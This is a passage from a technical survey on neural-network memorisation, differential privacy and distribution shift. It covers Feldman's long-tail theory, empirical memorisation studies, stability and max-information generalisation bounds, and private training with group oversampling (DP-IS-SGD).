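Almost all of the 9.2-point advantage on new photographs comes from the 184 atypical singletons, whose subtypes make up 18.4% of the data. The 500 outliers add less than 0.03 points, but the algorithm cannot distinguish them from the atypical singletons. The more accurate algorithm also has the larger train-test gap. Feldman points out that choosing an algorithm by standard generalisation bounds would mean fitting none of the singletons here, because those bounds have to hold even if every singleton is an outlier.

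His theorem gives the cost for any mixture of frequencies:

error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[ α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ] / E[ α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subtype, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subtype that has appeared exactly once. In the example, τ₁ is about 0.27/n, because 27% of the singletons are atypical. Feldman also calculates τ₁ for a Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are singletons. In a ten-class problem, failing to fit these singletons raises the error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15%.

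The same reasoning applies to singletons that may have the wrong label. If 10% of the labels in the example are wrong, fitting every singleton still gains about 7.4 points, although the model then fits about 68 wrong labels. But if a mislabelled photograph comes from a common subtype, the other photographs of that subtype reveal the correct label, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

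The conclusion depends on the premises. If no subtype has a frequency near 1/n, ignoring singletons barely increases error on new data. A network also doesn't need to memorise the label of a white camel if it can already recognise the camel by its shape.

This argument differs from Bayat and colleagues' mainly in its fourth premise. In their theorem, the model memorises each exception through features that no other photograph shares, so both the coupling and the benefit are zero. Feldman proves that coupling is strong for certain linear classifiers when examples of the same subtype resemble each other and different subtypes are nearly perpendicular. The benefit of memorisation therefore depends on whether the memorised details recur in other examples with the same label.

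A model may also need to store more than labels to learn accurately. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) describes a result by Brown and colleagues for problems with only one relevant training example. To learn from that example, an algorithm must retain information proportional to the example's length, most of it irrelevant to the task.

### Feldman and Zhang's estimates on image data

Feldman and Zhang ran the first empirical test of the theory. They removed the 32% of ImageNet's training examples with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 and retrained the network. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number of examples at random. The memorised examples were therefore slightly more useful than average.

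The theory also predicts, more specifically, that memorising an example helps with particular test examples of the same subtype. To test this, Feldman and Zhang estimated the influence of each training example on each test example. They calculated influence in the same way as the memorisation score, but used the model's accuracy on the test example instead of the training example. They then looked for pairs from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test example.

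They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, but only 35 in MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had an influence above the threshold. The two images in a pair usually looked alike.

Feldman and Zhang then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% on the whole test set, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 test images in the pairs. Those images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost overall. The removed examples had helped with a few similar images and made little difference to the rest, as the theory predicts.

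Some of this benefit is leakage, because pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these were similar images from different sources. Duplicates therefore cannot explain the whole effect, but the retraining experiment did not measure how much of the drop they caused.

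Feldman and Zhang also found that most memorisation happens below a network's last layer. When they kept a trained network's features and retrained only the last layer, 38 CIFAR-100 examples had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

### When rare subtypes become common

Fitting a singleton helps in proportion to its subtype's share of the test data, which a subpopulation shift can increase. Suppose that 90% of photographs come from common subtypes that every model labels correctly, and the other 10% come from subtypes that each appeared once in training. With two labels and perfect coupling, a model that memorises the singletons is 100% accurate, while one that guesses on the rare subtypes is 95% accurate. If the rare subtypes grow to half of the test data, the memorising model stays at 100% and the other falls to 75%. Memorisation then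 gives a smaller shift gap and better performance after the shift. With weaker coupling, the advantage would be smaller.

Even an outlier can become useful to memorise in this way. Memorising a subtype that makes up one in a million photographs adds 0.00005 percentage points of accuracy over guessing between two labels. If the subtype makes up 5% of the photographs where people use the model, memorising it adds 2.5 percentage points.

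Limiting memorisation can also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. In a ten-class example, Feldman calculates the effect of capping every memorisation score at 0.5, which reduces accuracy as much as a privacy guarantee for labels with ε of about 1.8. The cap reduces accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points in a group with 50,000 training examples and by about 3.5 in an otherwise similar group with 10,000. If the smaller group's share of the data rises from one sixth in training to one half in testing, the average drop in accuracy grows from about 1.8 points to 2.5.

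These figures are predictions from theory. Feldman and Zhang's test data came from the same distribution as their training data, so they did not measure how the benefit changes under shift. The argument also covers only subtypes that appeared in training with the correct label. If the singleton's label was wrong, memorising it does more harm as the subtype becomes more common.

### New combinations of rare features

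A test example can also combine rare features that never occurred together in training. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* analyses this case for a linear model. Each input has d features. Feature i is present with probability pᵢ, with a value of +1 or −1, and is otherwise 0. The target is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise ξ with standard deviation σ:

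y = Σᵢ βᵢ·xᵢ + ξ

An input contains about s features on average, and pᵢ falls in proportion to i^(−α), so most features are rare. There are far more features than training examples. Gradient descent starts with every weight at zero and finds the solution with the smallest weights among those with the lowest training loss. Without noise, this solution fits the training data exactly.

The proof uses the fact that most training examples contain at most one rare feature. Examples with no rare features determine the weights of the common ones. In an example with one rare feature, subtracting the contribution of the common features from the target then gives the rare feature's weight. Suppose two common features have weights 2 and 3, and the only training example containing a rare feature A also contains both of them. If all three features have value +1 and the target is 9, the weight of A must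 be 4. If another example shows that a rare feature B has weight 1, the model will correctly predict that A and B together add 5, even though no training example contains both. A model that did not fit the example containing A could not learn A's weight.

Without noise and with α above 1, the expected squared error on new data is at most of the order of

s · ( ln²d / (n·s) )^(1 − 1/α)

This bound shrinks as the number of training examples grows. It also holds for shifted data in which every input contains a chosen set of rare features, provided that the model recovered the weights of those features. The model does this for almost all the features in the training data. With noise, the theorem requires α above 2, and each chosen feature that appeared only once in training can add an error on the order of σ²·ln d. A feature that appeared five times adds about a fifth as much.

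This is a covariate shift, because the inputs change but the weights that determine the target do not. Linearity is much of the reason the model still predicts well, since a linear model that has learned two weights automatically adds them correctly. Neural networks do not always do this. In one experiment, networks had to add three handwritten digits. The digit 9 was rare in training but appeared in every test input. Networks that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well, while one that took all three as a single image did much worse.

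Another experiment used ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each character had a value from 0 to 9 and appeared once in training. Each test input contained two of them. Without weight decay, a network that processed the images separately and added the outputs had a test loss of 0.18. With strong weight decay, its training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0245, but its test loss rose to 2.87. The network that took all three images together had a test loss of about 23 in both cases, so memorisation alone was not enough for accurate predictions on the test inputs.

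Because the test reused the same ten pictures, it shows that a network can recall memorised images and combine them in new ways, but not that it can recognise new drawings of those characters. Strong weight decay also affects more than memorisation. The paper notes that memorisation can hurt when rare features are mislabelled or spuriously correlated with other features or labels.

### Self-supervised learning and stricter privacy

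Self-supervised learning trains a network, called an encoder, on unlabelled images. A masked autoencoder, for example, learns to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture. Researchers can then train a simple classifier on the encoder's representations and measure the classifier's accuracy, called downstream accuracy. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (Wang, Kaleem and colleagues, 2024) studies how downstream accuracy depends on memorisation.

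The usual memorisation score requires labels. An alternative that doesn't is based on how far apart an encoder's representations of several altered versions of an image are, such as different crops. The image counts as memorised to the extent that training on it brings these representations closer together. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no memorisation.

The team trained an encoder on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and then removed up to 16,000 of them. Downstream accuracy fell more when they removed the most memorised images than when they removed random ones. This was also true on STL-10, which has a different distribution, although the final classifier was trained on labelled STL-10 images. In a similar experiment on ImageNet, removing the 20,000 most memorised images lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 66.5%, while removing 20,000 random ones lowered it to 67.6%.

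They also trained masked autoencoders on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. An ε of infinity means ordinary training with no privacy guarantee.

| ε | Average memorisation | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.307 | 69.40% |
| 20 | 0.182 | 54.22% |
| 8 | 0.107 | 33.66% |

Wang and colleagues see this as another sign that self-supervised learning suffers without memorisation. But the clipping and noise in DP-SGD disturb everything the encoder learns, including patterns that thousands of images share. An encoder that had learned almost nothing would also have low memorisation and low accuracy. The private runs used smaller batches than the private training method normally uses, because CIFAR-10 has too few images. This probably made the results worse, since the same amount of noise has a greater effect on the average gradient of a small batch.

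The size of the drop also suggests that more than memorisation was involved. Accuracy fell by almost 36 points at ε = 8, whereas removing the 20,000 most memorised ImageNet images lowered it by 3.4 points, although the two experiments are not directly comparable. In ordinary training, memorisation kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, so more memorisation does not always come with higher accuracy. A more informative experiment would measure accuracy separately on typical and atypical images. If the loss of memorisation caused the drop, accuracy should fall mostly on the atypical images.

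Another experiment in the study has a similar weakness. The team added a penalty that pushed apart the representations of altered versions of the same image, and both memorisation and accuracy fell. But classification is easier when versions of the same image have similar representations, so the penalty could have lowered accuracy directly rather than by reducing memorisation.

### Harmless and harmful fitting of noise

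Reducing memorisation does not always lower accuracy. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, studied CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. They gave 500 training images incorrect or imprecise captions. On a memorisation measure designed for CLIP, these pairs scored 0.586 on average, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned pairs. Removing the kinds of examples that CLIP memorised most, mainly badly captioned pairs, improved its performance on new data. This result probably differs from that of the self-supervised study partly because unlabelled images have no captions to get wrong.

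Li and colleagues argue that research on memorisation too often fails to distinguish valid rare examples from errors. They describe a way to separate the two by checking whether independently trained models agree on an example and whether small adversarial changes to the input reduce accuracy. Models tend to agree on valid rare examples and lose little accuracy when those inputs are changed. This weakens Feldman's third premise, because a real photograph contains information beyond how many times its subtype has appeared. Such checks are still unlikely to be perfect, and a model that skips every doubtful example will miss some valid ones.

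Fitting an error is not always harmful either. Bayat and colleagues show this with a regression task, in which the model predicts a number. The correct answer depends only on a core feature x_y, but the training targets contain random errors. The input also includes example-specific features with standard deviation σ_ε. The researchers trained models until the training loss was below 10⁻⁶, so every model fitted the errors, but the results depended on σ_ε:

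- At σ_ε = 10⁻⁴, the model learned the correct function of x_y and used the example-specific features to fit the remaining errors. Its predictions had a sharp spike at each training example but were close to correct nearby. This is benign overfitting.
- At σ_ε = 10⁻³, the model learned the correct function only partly and relied on the example-specific features for much of the rest. This is malign overfitting, the same kind of failure as in the cow and camel example.
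- At σ_ε = 0, the model had nothing but x_y with which to fit the errors. It learned a highly irregular function that was wrong between the training points, which Bayat and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting.

These cases differ in how strong the example-specific features are relative to the core feature. In a linear model, gradient descent can fit an example through its own random features at a speed proportional to σ_ε². Raising σ_ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ therefore makes memorisation 100 times faster, and memorisation can then remove the training error before the model has learned the core feature. If the example-specific features are present but weak, the model learns the general pattern first and can then use them to memorise the examples it still gets wrong.

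In the benign case, which Bayat and colleagues call "good" memorisation, fitting the errors does not make the model's predictions much worse, but it does not improve them either. In Feldman's argument, by contrast, a memorised example improves predictions on others of its subtype.

Benign overfitting can also become harmful after a distribution shift. Suppose a linear model has learned the core feature and fitted n random errors of typical size σ_ξ through d example-specific features, with d much larger than n. On a new example, the memorised part adds an error of about

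σ_ξ · √(n/d) · (σ_test / σ_train)

where σ_train and σ_test are the standard deviations of the example-specific features in the training and test data. With 100 training examples and 10,000 such features, the added error is a tenth of σ_ξ when the two standard deviations are equal. If the features vary ten times as much in the test data, perhaps because a new camera produces noisier images, the added error is as large as the original errors in the training targets.

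## What differential privacy guarantees when the test distribution changes

Differential privacy is defined by comparing the models that an algorithm would produce from two almost identical training sets, without reference to test data. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) derive a consequence for test data in two steps. First, differential privacy implies total-variation stability, which means that changing one training example alters the probability of any outcome of training by at most a fixed amount. Second, stability implies distributional generalisation, which means that every bounded measure of the model's behaviour has nearly the same average on the training data as on fresh data from the same distribution. The consequences for data from a different distribution depend on the kind of shift.

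### From privacy to stability

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A training algorithm A is Δ-stable if, for all neighbouring training sets S and S′ and every set B of possible models,

Pr[ A(S) ∈ B ] ≤ Pr[ A(S′) ∈ B ] + Δ

Differential privacy limits the ratio of the two probabilities, apart from the allowance δ, while stability limits their difference. The simplest conversion subtracts Pr[ A(S′) ∈ B ] from both sides of the privacy inequality, which gives Δ = e^ε − 1 + δ. This bound is useless once ε exceeds about 0.69, because it is then above 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

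A better conversion uses the privacy inequality twice. Let p be the probability of B after training on S, and q its probability after training on S′, with p the larger. The inequality applies to B, and also to the opposite event with the datasets swapped:

p ≤ e^ε · q + δ

1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p) + δ

Adding the two lines and solving for p − q gives

p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

Kulynych and colleagues prove that no smaller bound follows from ε and δ alone. For example, an algorithm that reports one person's yes-or-no answer correctly with probability 75% and reverses it otherwise has δ = 0 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. It reports "yes" with probability 75% if the answer was yes and 25% if it was no. The difference is 0.5, which equals the bound.

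The same formula gives an upper bound on the memorisation score, because p − q is example i's score when B is the set of models that label i correctly. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proves a looser upper bound of 1 − e^(−ε) for δ = 0. The table compares the three bounds, also for δ = 0.

| ε | e^ε − 1 | 1 − e^(−ε) | (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
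| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1 | above 1 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 3 | above 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 8 | above 1 | 0.9997 | 0.999 |

If a network labels a photograph correctly in 98% of runs that train on it and 35% of runs that don't, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.63, which is impossible at ε = 1. Training on the photograph cuts the chance of an error from 65% to 2%, a factor of 32.5, so ε must be at least about 3.5.

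The cap on the memorisation score requires an ε defined for adding or removing one example, whereas the generalisation theorem below uses an ε defined for replacing one. Replacing an example doubles ε, so a guarantee of ε = 1 becomes ε = 2, and the bound rises from 0.46 to 0.76.

### Why the bound is nearly empty at common budgets

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes ε below 10 as a common rule of thumb in deep learning. At ε = 8, the bound allows a model to label an example correctly 99.97% of the time if it was trained on that example and 0.03% of the time if it was not, which gives a memorisation score close to the maximum.

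A network with ε = 8 may memorise less than this, because ε has to cover even very rare outcomes of training, whereas total variation depends mostly on the common ones. Suppose an algorithm clips every example's gradient to length 1, adds the gradients up once, and releases the sum with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Adding or removing an example changes the distribution of the result by a total variation of at most 0.38. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the same algorithm has an ε of about 4.4, for which the formula gives a looser bound of 0.98.

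The 2025 paper finds a similar difference for the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, released with ε = 10.6. A standard calculation from ε gives an upper bound of more than 99 percentage points on how much an attacker trying to infer a personal attribute can gain over guessing. A calculation from the full trade-off between the attacker's two kinds of error gives an upper bound of 52 points, or Δ = 0.52.

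For DP-SGD, Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, avoid ε altogether. They analyse a version that uses every example once per pass through the data, at a randomly chosen step. With M steps per pass, E passes and noise multiplier σ,

Δ ≤ ½ · √( ( 1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1) / M )^E − 1 )

For 500 steps per pass, 50 passes and σ = 1, this limits every example's memorisation score to at most 0.22. Even this bound is probably pessimistic for deep networks. When Ertan and van Dijk tried to identify which examples had been used to train private image networks, their attacks did little better than guessing.

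Anyone using differential privacy for generalisation should therefore calculate Δ directly. Δ does not fully replace ε when the aim is privacy. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) shows that choosing the noise to meet a target for the attacker's overall advantage requires less noise, but can make attacks more successful at low false-positive rates.

### From stability to distributional generalisation

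Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, introduced the idea with an experiment on CIFAR-10. They divided the images into animals and objects, labelled 30% of the cats in the training set as objects, and trained a network until it fitted every label. On the test set, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected. Distributional generalisation therefore does not imply accuracy, because a network can reproduce the errors in its training labels.

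Nakkiran and Bansal's conjectures cover certain families of measurements, while Kulynych and colleagues require the property for every function φ that takes a labelled example and a model and returns a number between 0 and 1. For example, φ could be 1 when the model mistakes a cow on sand for a camel and 0 otherwise. The average of φ on training examples must be within Δ of its average on fresh examples. An ordinary network with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy fails this condition for any Δ below 0.2.

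The proof that stability is enough takes three steps:

1. Draw n − 1 training examples and one more example, z. Train on all n and measure φ on z. Since z is no different from the other training examples, the expected result is the training average.
2. Replace z in the training set with another fresh example, z′, and retrain, but still measure φ on z. The two training sets are neighbours, so stability limits the change in the expected result to Δ.
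3. The model has now not seen z, so the expected result is the test average.

With ε = 0.1, a model that averages 100% accuracy on its training data must average at least 95% on fresh data. With ε = 1 the minimum is 54%, and with ε = 8 it is less than 0.1%.

These averages over many training sets and runs can be misleading about a single model. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that half the time produces a classifier with no training errors and half the time one that gets every training example wrong. Both classifiers are right on about half of fresh examples. Training and test accuracy both average 50%, but a perfect training score is no evidence of a good model. Stability rules out such extreme cases when the training set is large enough. With at least 2/Δ² examples, the expected absolute gap is at most 4Δ. For Δ = 0.05, that means 800 examples and an expected gap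 of at most 0.2.

### When the shift reweights cases seen in training

Nothing so far involves a shift, but the theorem covers every bounded measure, including the accuracy on one group. A subpopulation shift changes only each group's share of the distribution. Let β_g be group g's share of the new distribution.

Kulynych and colleagues prove that stability limits the gap for each group separately. The proof is the same, except that z and z′ both come from the group in question. On average over training sets that contain the group, its training loss is then within Δ of its loss on fresh data. Multiplying each group's gap by its new share and adding up gives

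| Σ β_g · L_g(training) − Σ β_g · L_g(fresh) | ≤ Σ β_g · Δ = Δ

where L_g is the expected loss on group g, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum over L_g(training) is the training loss after reweighting the groups to their new proportions. The sum over L_g(fresh) is the loss on the new distribution. The two match to within Δ, however large the change in proportions.

The separate limit for each group is essential because applying the general theorem to a group that makes up 5% of the data would mean dividing the bound by 0.05. At ε = 0.1, this would raise the bound from 0.05 to 1, making it useless.

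The table compares a hypothetical private model with the memorising model in Bayat and colleagues' theorem. Both are trained on the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, 90% of which show the animal on its usual background, and tested on a set in which each combination of animal and background makes up a quarter. The private model has an ε of 0.1 and an expected training accuracy of 95% on matching photographs and 20% on mismatched ones.

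| | Training accuracy | Reweighted training accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private model | 87.5% | 57.5% | 52.5% to 62.5% |
| Memorising model | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Reweighted training accuracy roughly predicts the private model's accuracy after the shift, but not the memorising model's, because the memorising model has stored the answers to the mismatched photographs. However, the private model is only slightly more accurate than the memorising model after the shift, and its accuracy still falls by about 30 points. Stability limits the gap between reweighted training accuracy and accuracy after the shift, but it doesn't limit the shift gap or the number of errors after the shift.

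This kind of guarantee is mainly useful for improving a model during training. Sagawa and colleagues' large networks fitted every example in the reweighted training data, but still had a worst-group test error above 60% on CelebA. With a small Δ, such a large gap between training and test error could not occur on average. If giving rare groups more weight raises their training accuracy, the model's accuracy on new examples from those groups must be nearly the same. Kulynych and colleagues use this to justify sampling rare groups more often in private training.

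The result applies only if the developer knows which group each training example belongs to and what the new proportions will be. The inputs and labels within each group must keep the same distribution, so the cows on sand in the test set must resemble those in the training set. Each group also needs at least one training example, and a useful estimate needs more, because accuracy measured on one example can only be 0% or 100%. Even under these conditions, training accuracy may be poor. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that a private model may have to make errors on very small groups, and their theorem implies only that such errors are about as common in training as in testing.

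The same result covers label shift, with the classes as the groups. A weaker result holds for covariate shift if every test input could also have occurred in training. It comes from multiplying each input's loss by the ratio of its test frequency to its training frequency, then applying the general theorem. If this ratio never exceeds W, the reweighted training loss is within W·Δ of the new test loss. With W = 5 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.25.

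### When the shift brings new kinds of input

If the training distribution contains only photographs taken on grass or sand, reweighting it cannot produce a photograph of a camel on snow. W is therefore infinite, and the bound gives no guarantee.

Even with a better proof, the privacy budget ε alone could not guarantee accuracy on a new test distribution. Suppose someone adds a rule to a privately trained model that labels every picture with snow "cow". The rule does not depend on the training data, so ε stays the same, and accuracy on grass and sand does not change. But the model is now wrong about every camel on snow. A rule that labelled every picture with snow "camel" would have the same ε and get all of those camels right. Differential privacy does limit how much one training example can change the model's answer to a new picture, but this does not make the answer correct.

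There is a partial exception for changes that a developer can imitate. Kulynych and colleagues list robustness to corrupted inputs among the properties their theorem covers. If the new camera will blur every picture in a known way, the developer can blur the training photographs and measure the model's accuracy on them. On average, that accuracy will be within Δ of the accuracy on new photographs with the same blur. The theorem does not guarantee that accuracy on the original, sharp training photographs will be similarly close to accuracy on the blurred new ones.

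### A private classifier that looks only at the background

A classifier can memorise nothing, satisfy the strictest possible privacy guarantee, and still fail when backgrounds change. For example, a program that always answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand ignores its training data, so ε = 0, Δ = 0 and every memorisation score is 0. It correctly classifies 90% of photographs from the training distribution and 50% when the backgrounds are balanced. If all cows are on sand and all camels are on grass, it is always wrong.

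The same can happen when the program learns the rule from data. Suppose it chooses between "grass means cow" and "grass means camel" by counting how many training photographs fit each rule. In the example, 900 fit the first and 100 fit the second, a difference of 800. Adding or removing one photograph changes the difference by 1, so adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to it makes the choice ε-private. At ε = 0.1, the noise is typically around 10, and the chance that it reverses the choice is less than one in 10³⁵. The program almost always learns to rely on the spurious feature, although no single photograph has any noticeable influence.

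The main limitation of differential privacy as a defence against distribution shift is that it restricts what a model can learn from one example, but hundreds of examples share a spurious correlation. A model can learn the correlation with little loss of privacy, just as it can learn the shape of a cow, because neither depends on any one example.

The failure is at least visible in the training data. The background classifier gets 100 of the 1,000 training photographs wrong, all of them mismatched. A developer who breaks down training accuracy by background will find 0% accuracy on cows on sand and camels on grass. A network that had memorised those photographs would get them all right, so the same fault would not show in its training accuracy.

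To see the failure, a developer needs examples where the animal and background don't match, such as a cow on sand, and has to think to check the background. If every cow in the training set stood on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that used only the background would have perfect training accuracy, whether or not it was trained privately. Differential privacy also doesn't fix the problem once the developer has found it. Private training may learn the animal's shape, but the definition doesn't require it to.

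### The transfer theorem behind claims of robustness

Some researchers have nevertheless expected private models to be robust to distribution shift. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, write that theoretical work has shown that differential privacy gives better generalisation guarantees for "out of distribution examples". They tested private models on hospital records and found no general improvement in robustness. The theoretical work they cite, *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019), proves a different result.

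Jung and colleagues study an analyst who asks a series of questions about one dataset, such as what share of patients are over 65, and chooses each question based on earlier answers. This can lead to overfitting, because the analyst may ask about patterns that are in the dataset only by chance. A private algorithm answers the questions, usually by adding noise. The transfer theorem shows when its answers also hold for the population the dataset came from.

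Suppose the algorithm is (ε, δ)-private, and that with probability at least 1 − β all its answers are within α of the true values in the dataset. Then for any positive c and d, all the answers are within

α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the population values, except with probability at most β/c + δ/d. For example, with α = 0.02, ε = 0.05, c = d = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 10⁻⁶, the answers are within about 0.10 of the population values with a probability of about 99%.

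The proof uses a hypothetical dataset, drawn after the analyst has finished from all the datasets that could have led to the same answers, in proportion to their probability. The answers must be accurate for most of these datasets too, so each is close to the average of the correct answers across them. Privacy ensures that this average is close to the population value, because the answers reveal little about any one record.

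The theorem covers only the population from which the dataset was drawn. If the dataset comes from a hospital's 2008 patients, the theorem provides no guarantee for 2009, when the hospital might use different record-keeping software. Jung and colleagues call their result "out-of-sample" accuracy, meaning accuracy on new data from the same distribution, and this term probably caused the confusion. "Robust generalization", a term from related work that Kulynych and colleagues discuss, can also be misread as robustness to shift. It means that the training and test averages are close with high probability. Suriyakumar and colleagues' negative result therefore does not contradict the theorem.

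### Max-information bounds for deep networks

The transfer theorem is of little use for a deep network with a typical privacy budget, since e^ε − 1 exceeds 1 for any ε above 0.69. *From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) obtains useful guarantees for private deep networks from max-information, which measures how much a trained model reveals about its whole training set.

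An algorithm has max-information κ, with an allowance β, if for every event O

Pr[ (model, its own training set) ∈ O ] ≤ e^κ · Pr[ (model, an unrelated dataset) ∈ O ] + β

The unrelated dataset has n examples, like the training set, and comes from the same distribution. Let O be the event that the model's average loss on a dataset differs from its average loss over the distribution by more than t. For the unrelated dataset, the probability of O is at most 2e^(−2nt²), by a standard inequality. For the model's own training set, the probability is at most e^κ times that bound, plus β, so it stays small as long as t is somewhat greater than √(κ/(2n)). This guarantee holds with high probability for a single trained model, not only on average over many.

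An earlier result bounded κ by about nε²/2, but only for algorithms with δ = 0, which do not include DP-SGD. Lampert and colleagues reduce this bound to about nε²/8 and extend it to algorithms with δ above 0. They also prove that no finite bound on κ can be derived from n, ε and δ if β is smaller than nδ. For DP-SGD, they get better results from Rényi differential privacy, a related definition that describes the noise in more detail.

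They applied this to networks trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. The loss ranges from 0 to 1, and the last column gives an upper limit on the average loss for fresh data.

| Parameters | κ | Training loss | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,946 | 757 | 0.705 | 0.780 |
| 5.9 million | 342 | 0.748 | 0.797 |
| 13.2 million | 757 | 0.782 | 0.848 |

The limits are only 0.05 to 0.08 above the training loss, even for a network with 13 million parameters, and Lampert and colleagues obtained them without setting aside any data. But the networks perform poorly, with training losses of 0.7 or more. On MNIST the method gave a limit of 0.248 for a network with a training loss of 0.164. Lampert and colleagues caution that such limits are conservative and should not guide practice. In their analysis κ grows in proportion to n at a fixed level of privacy, so more data alone does not tighten the guarantee,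 although it can make stronger privacy practical.

These bounds assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. They apply to the average loss and are much weaker for small groups. With κ = 757 and 50,000 training examples, √(κ/2n) is about 0.09, but it rises to 0.39 for a group with 2,500 of those examples and to 0.87 for a group with 500. A subpopulation shift towards such a group could raise the loss far above the guaranteed bound. For inputs of a kind absent from training, max-information gives no bound.

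## Private training when the mix of groups changes

Differential privacy offers the most when only the mix of groups changes, but even then it does not guarantee good accuracy. DP-SGD tends to lower accuracy most for small groups, so a private model can lose more accuracy than an ordinary one when those groups become common.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary network was 97% accurate on new 8s and 99% on new 2s. A network trained privately, using DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, was 77% accurate on 8s and 98% on 2s. On test data with equal numbers of these two digits, the ordinary network would average 98% and the private one 87.5%.

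Clipping alone and noise alone each left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so the large drop came from combining them. Training for longer did not reverse the drop. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, after making each rare in the training data. Group size was not the only factor, because the private network did well on reptiles in a set of wildlife photographs even though they were fairly rare. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) shows mathematically that the size of a group's features has an effect, as well as its share of the data.

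More recent results are less uniform. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, compared private and ordinary models on six datasets, mostly at ε = 5. DP-SGD widened the differences between groups on some datasets but not on others, and the result also depended on the measure. On census data about income, it widened the difference in accuracy but not in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. An earlier study had suggested that the problem disappears when developers tune the training settings for the private model instead of reusing those of the ordinary one. Demelius and colleagues found that such tuning can help, but not reliably.

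### Why oversampling fails in networks that memorise

The usual remedy for a small group is to sample its examples more often in training or to multiply their loss by a weight. Neither helps much when the network can fit every training example. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton tried weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but for most ratios the final network behaved like one trained without them.

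Importance weights make little difference to a memorised example because it has so little error left. If the remaining error on a photograph is 0.001, a weight of 50 raises its contribution to the gradient to 0.05, which is a tenth of a photograph's contribution at the start of training. As the error shrinks further, the weight matters even less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, using gradient descent's bias towards the max-margin classifier.

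GroupDRO has the same weakness, because it gives more weight to the group with the highest training loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CelebA to recognise blond hair. ERM and GroupDRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on new examples from the worst group. Both networks were almost perfect on every group in the training set, so GroupDRO had no group with a high loss to give more weight to. But on Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

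### How DP-IS-SGD works

In private training, loss weights also conflict with clipping. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) points out that DP-SGD has to clip an example's whole contribution, including its weight. If the clipping threshold is 1, a weight of 29 scales a gradient of length 1 up to length 29, and clipping then scales it back to 1.

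Oversampling avoids this problem because it changes how often an example contributes, not how much it contributes each time. But an example that contributes more often also reveals more about itself. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote that oversampling could not be combined directly with DP-SGD, because the standard privacy calculation does not hold for oversampled inputs. Kulynych and colleagues adapted the calculation. Their method, DP-IS-SGD (IS stands for importance sampling), differs from DP-SGD in how it draws a batch:

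1. It includes each training example in the batch independently, with probability p = p̄ / (m·q_g). Here p̄ is the average sampling rate, m the number of groups, and q_g the share of the training data that belongs to the example's group.
2. It clips the gradients and adds noise in the same way as DP-SGD.
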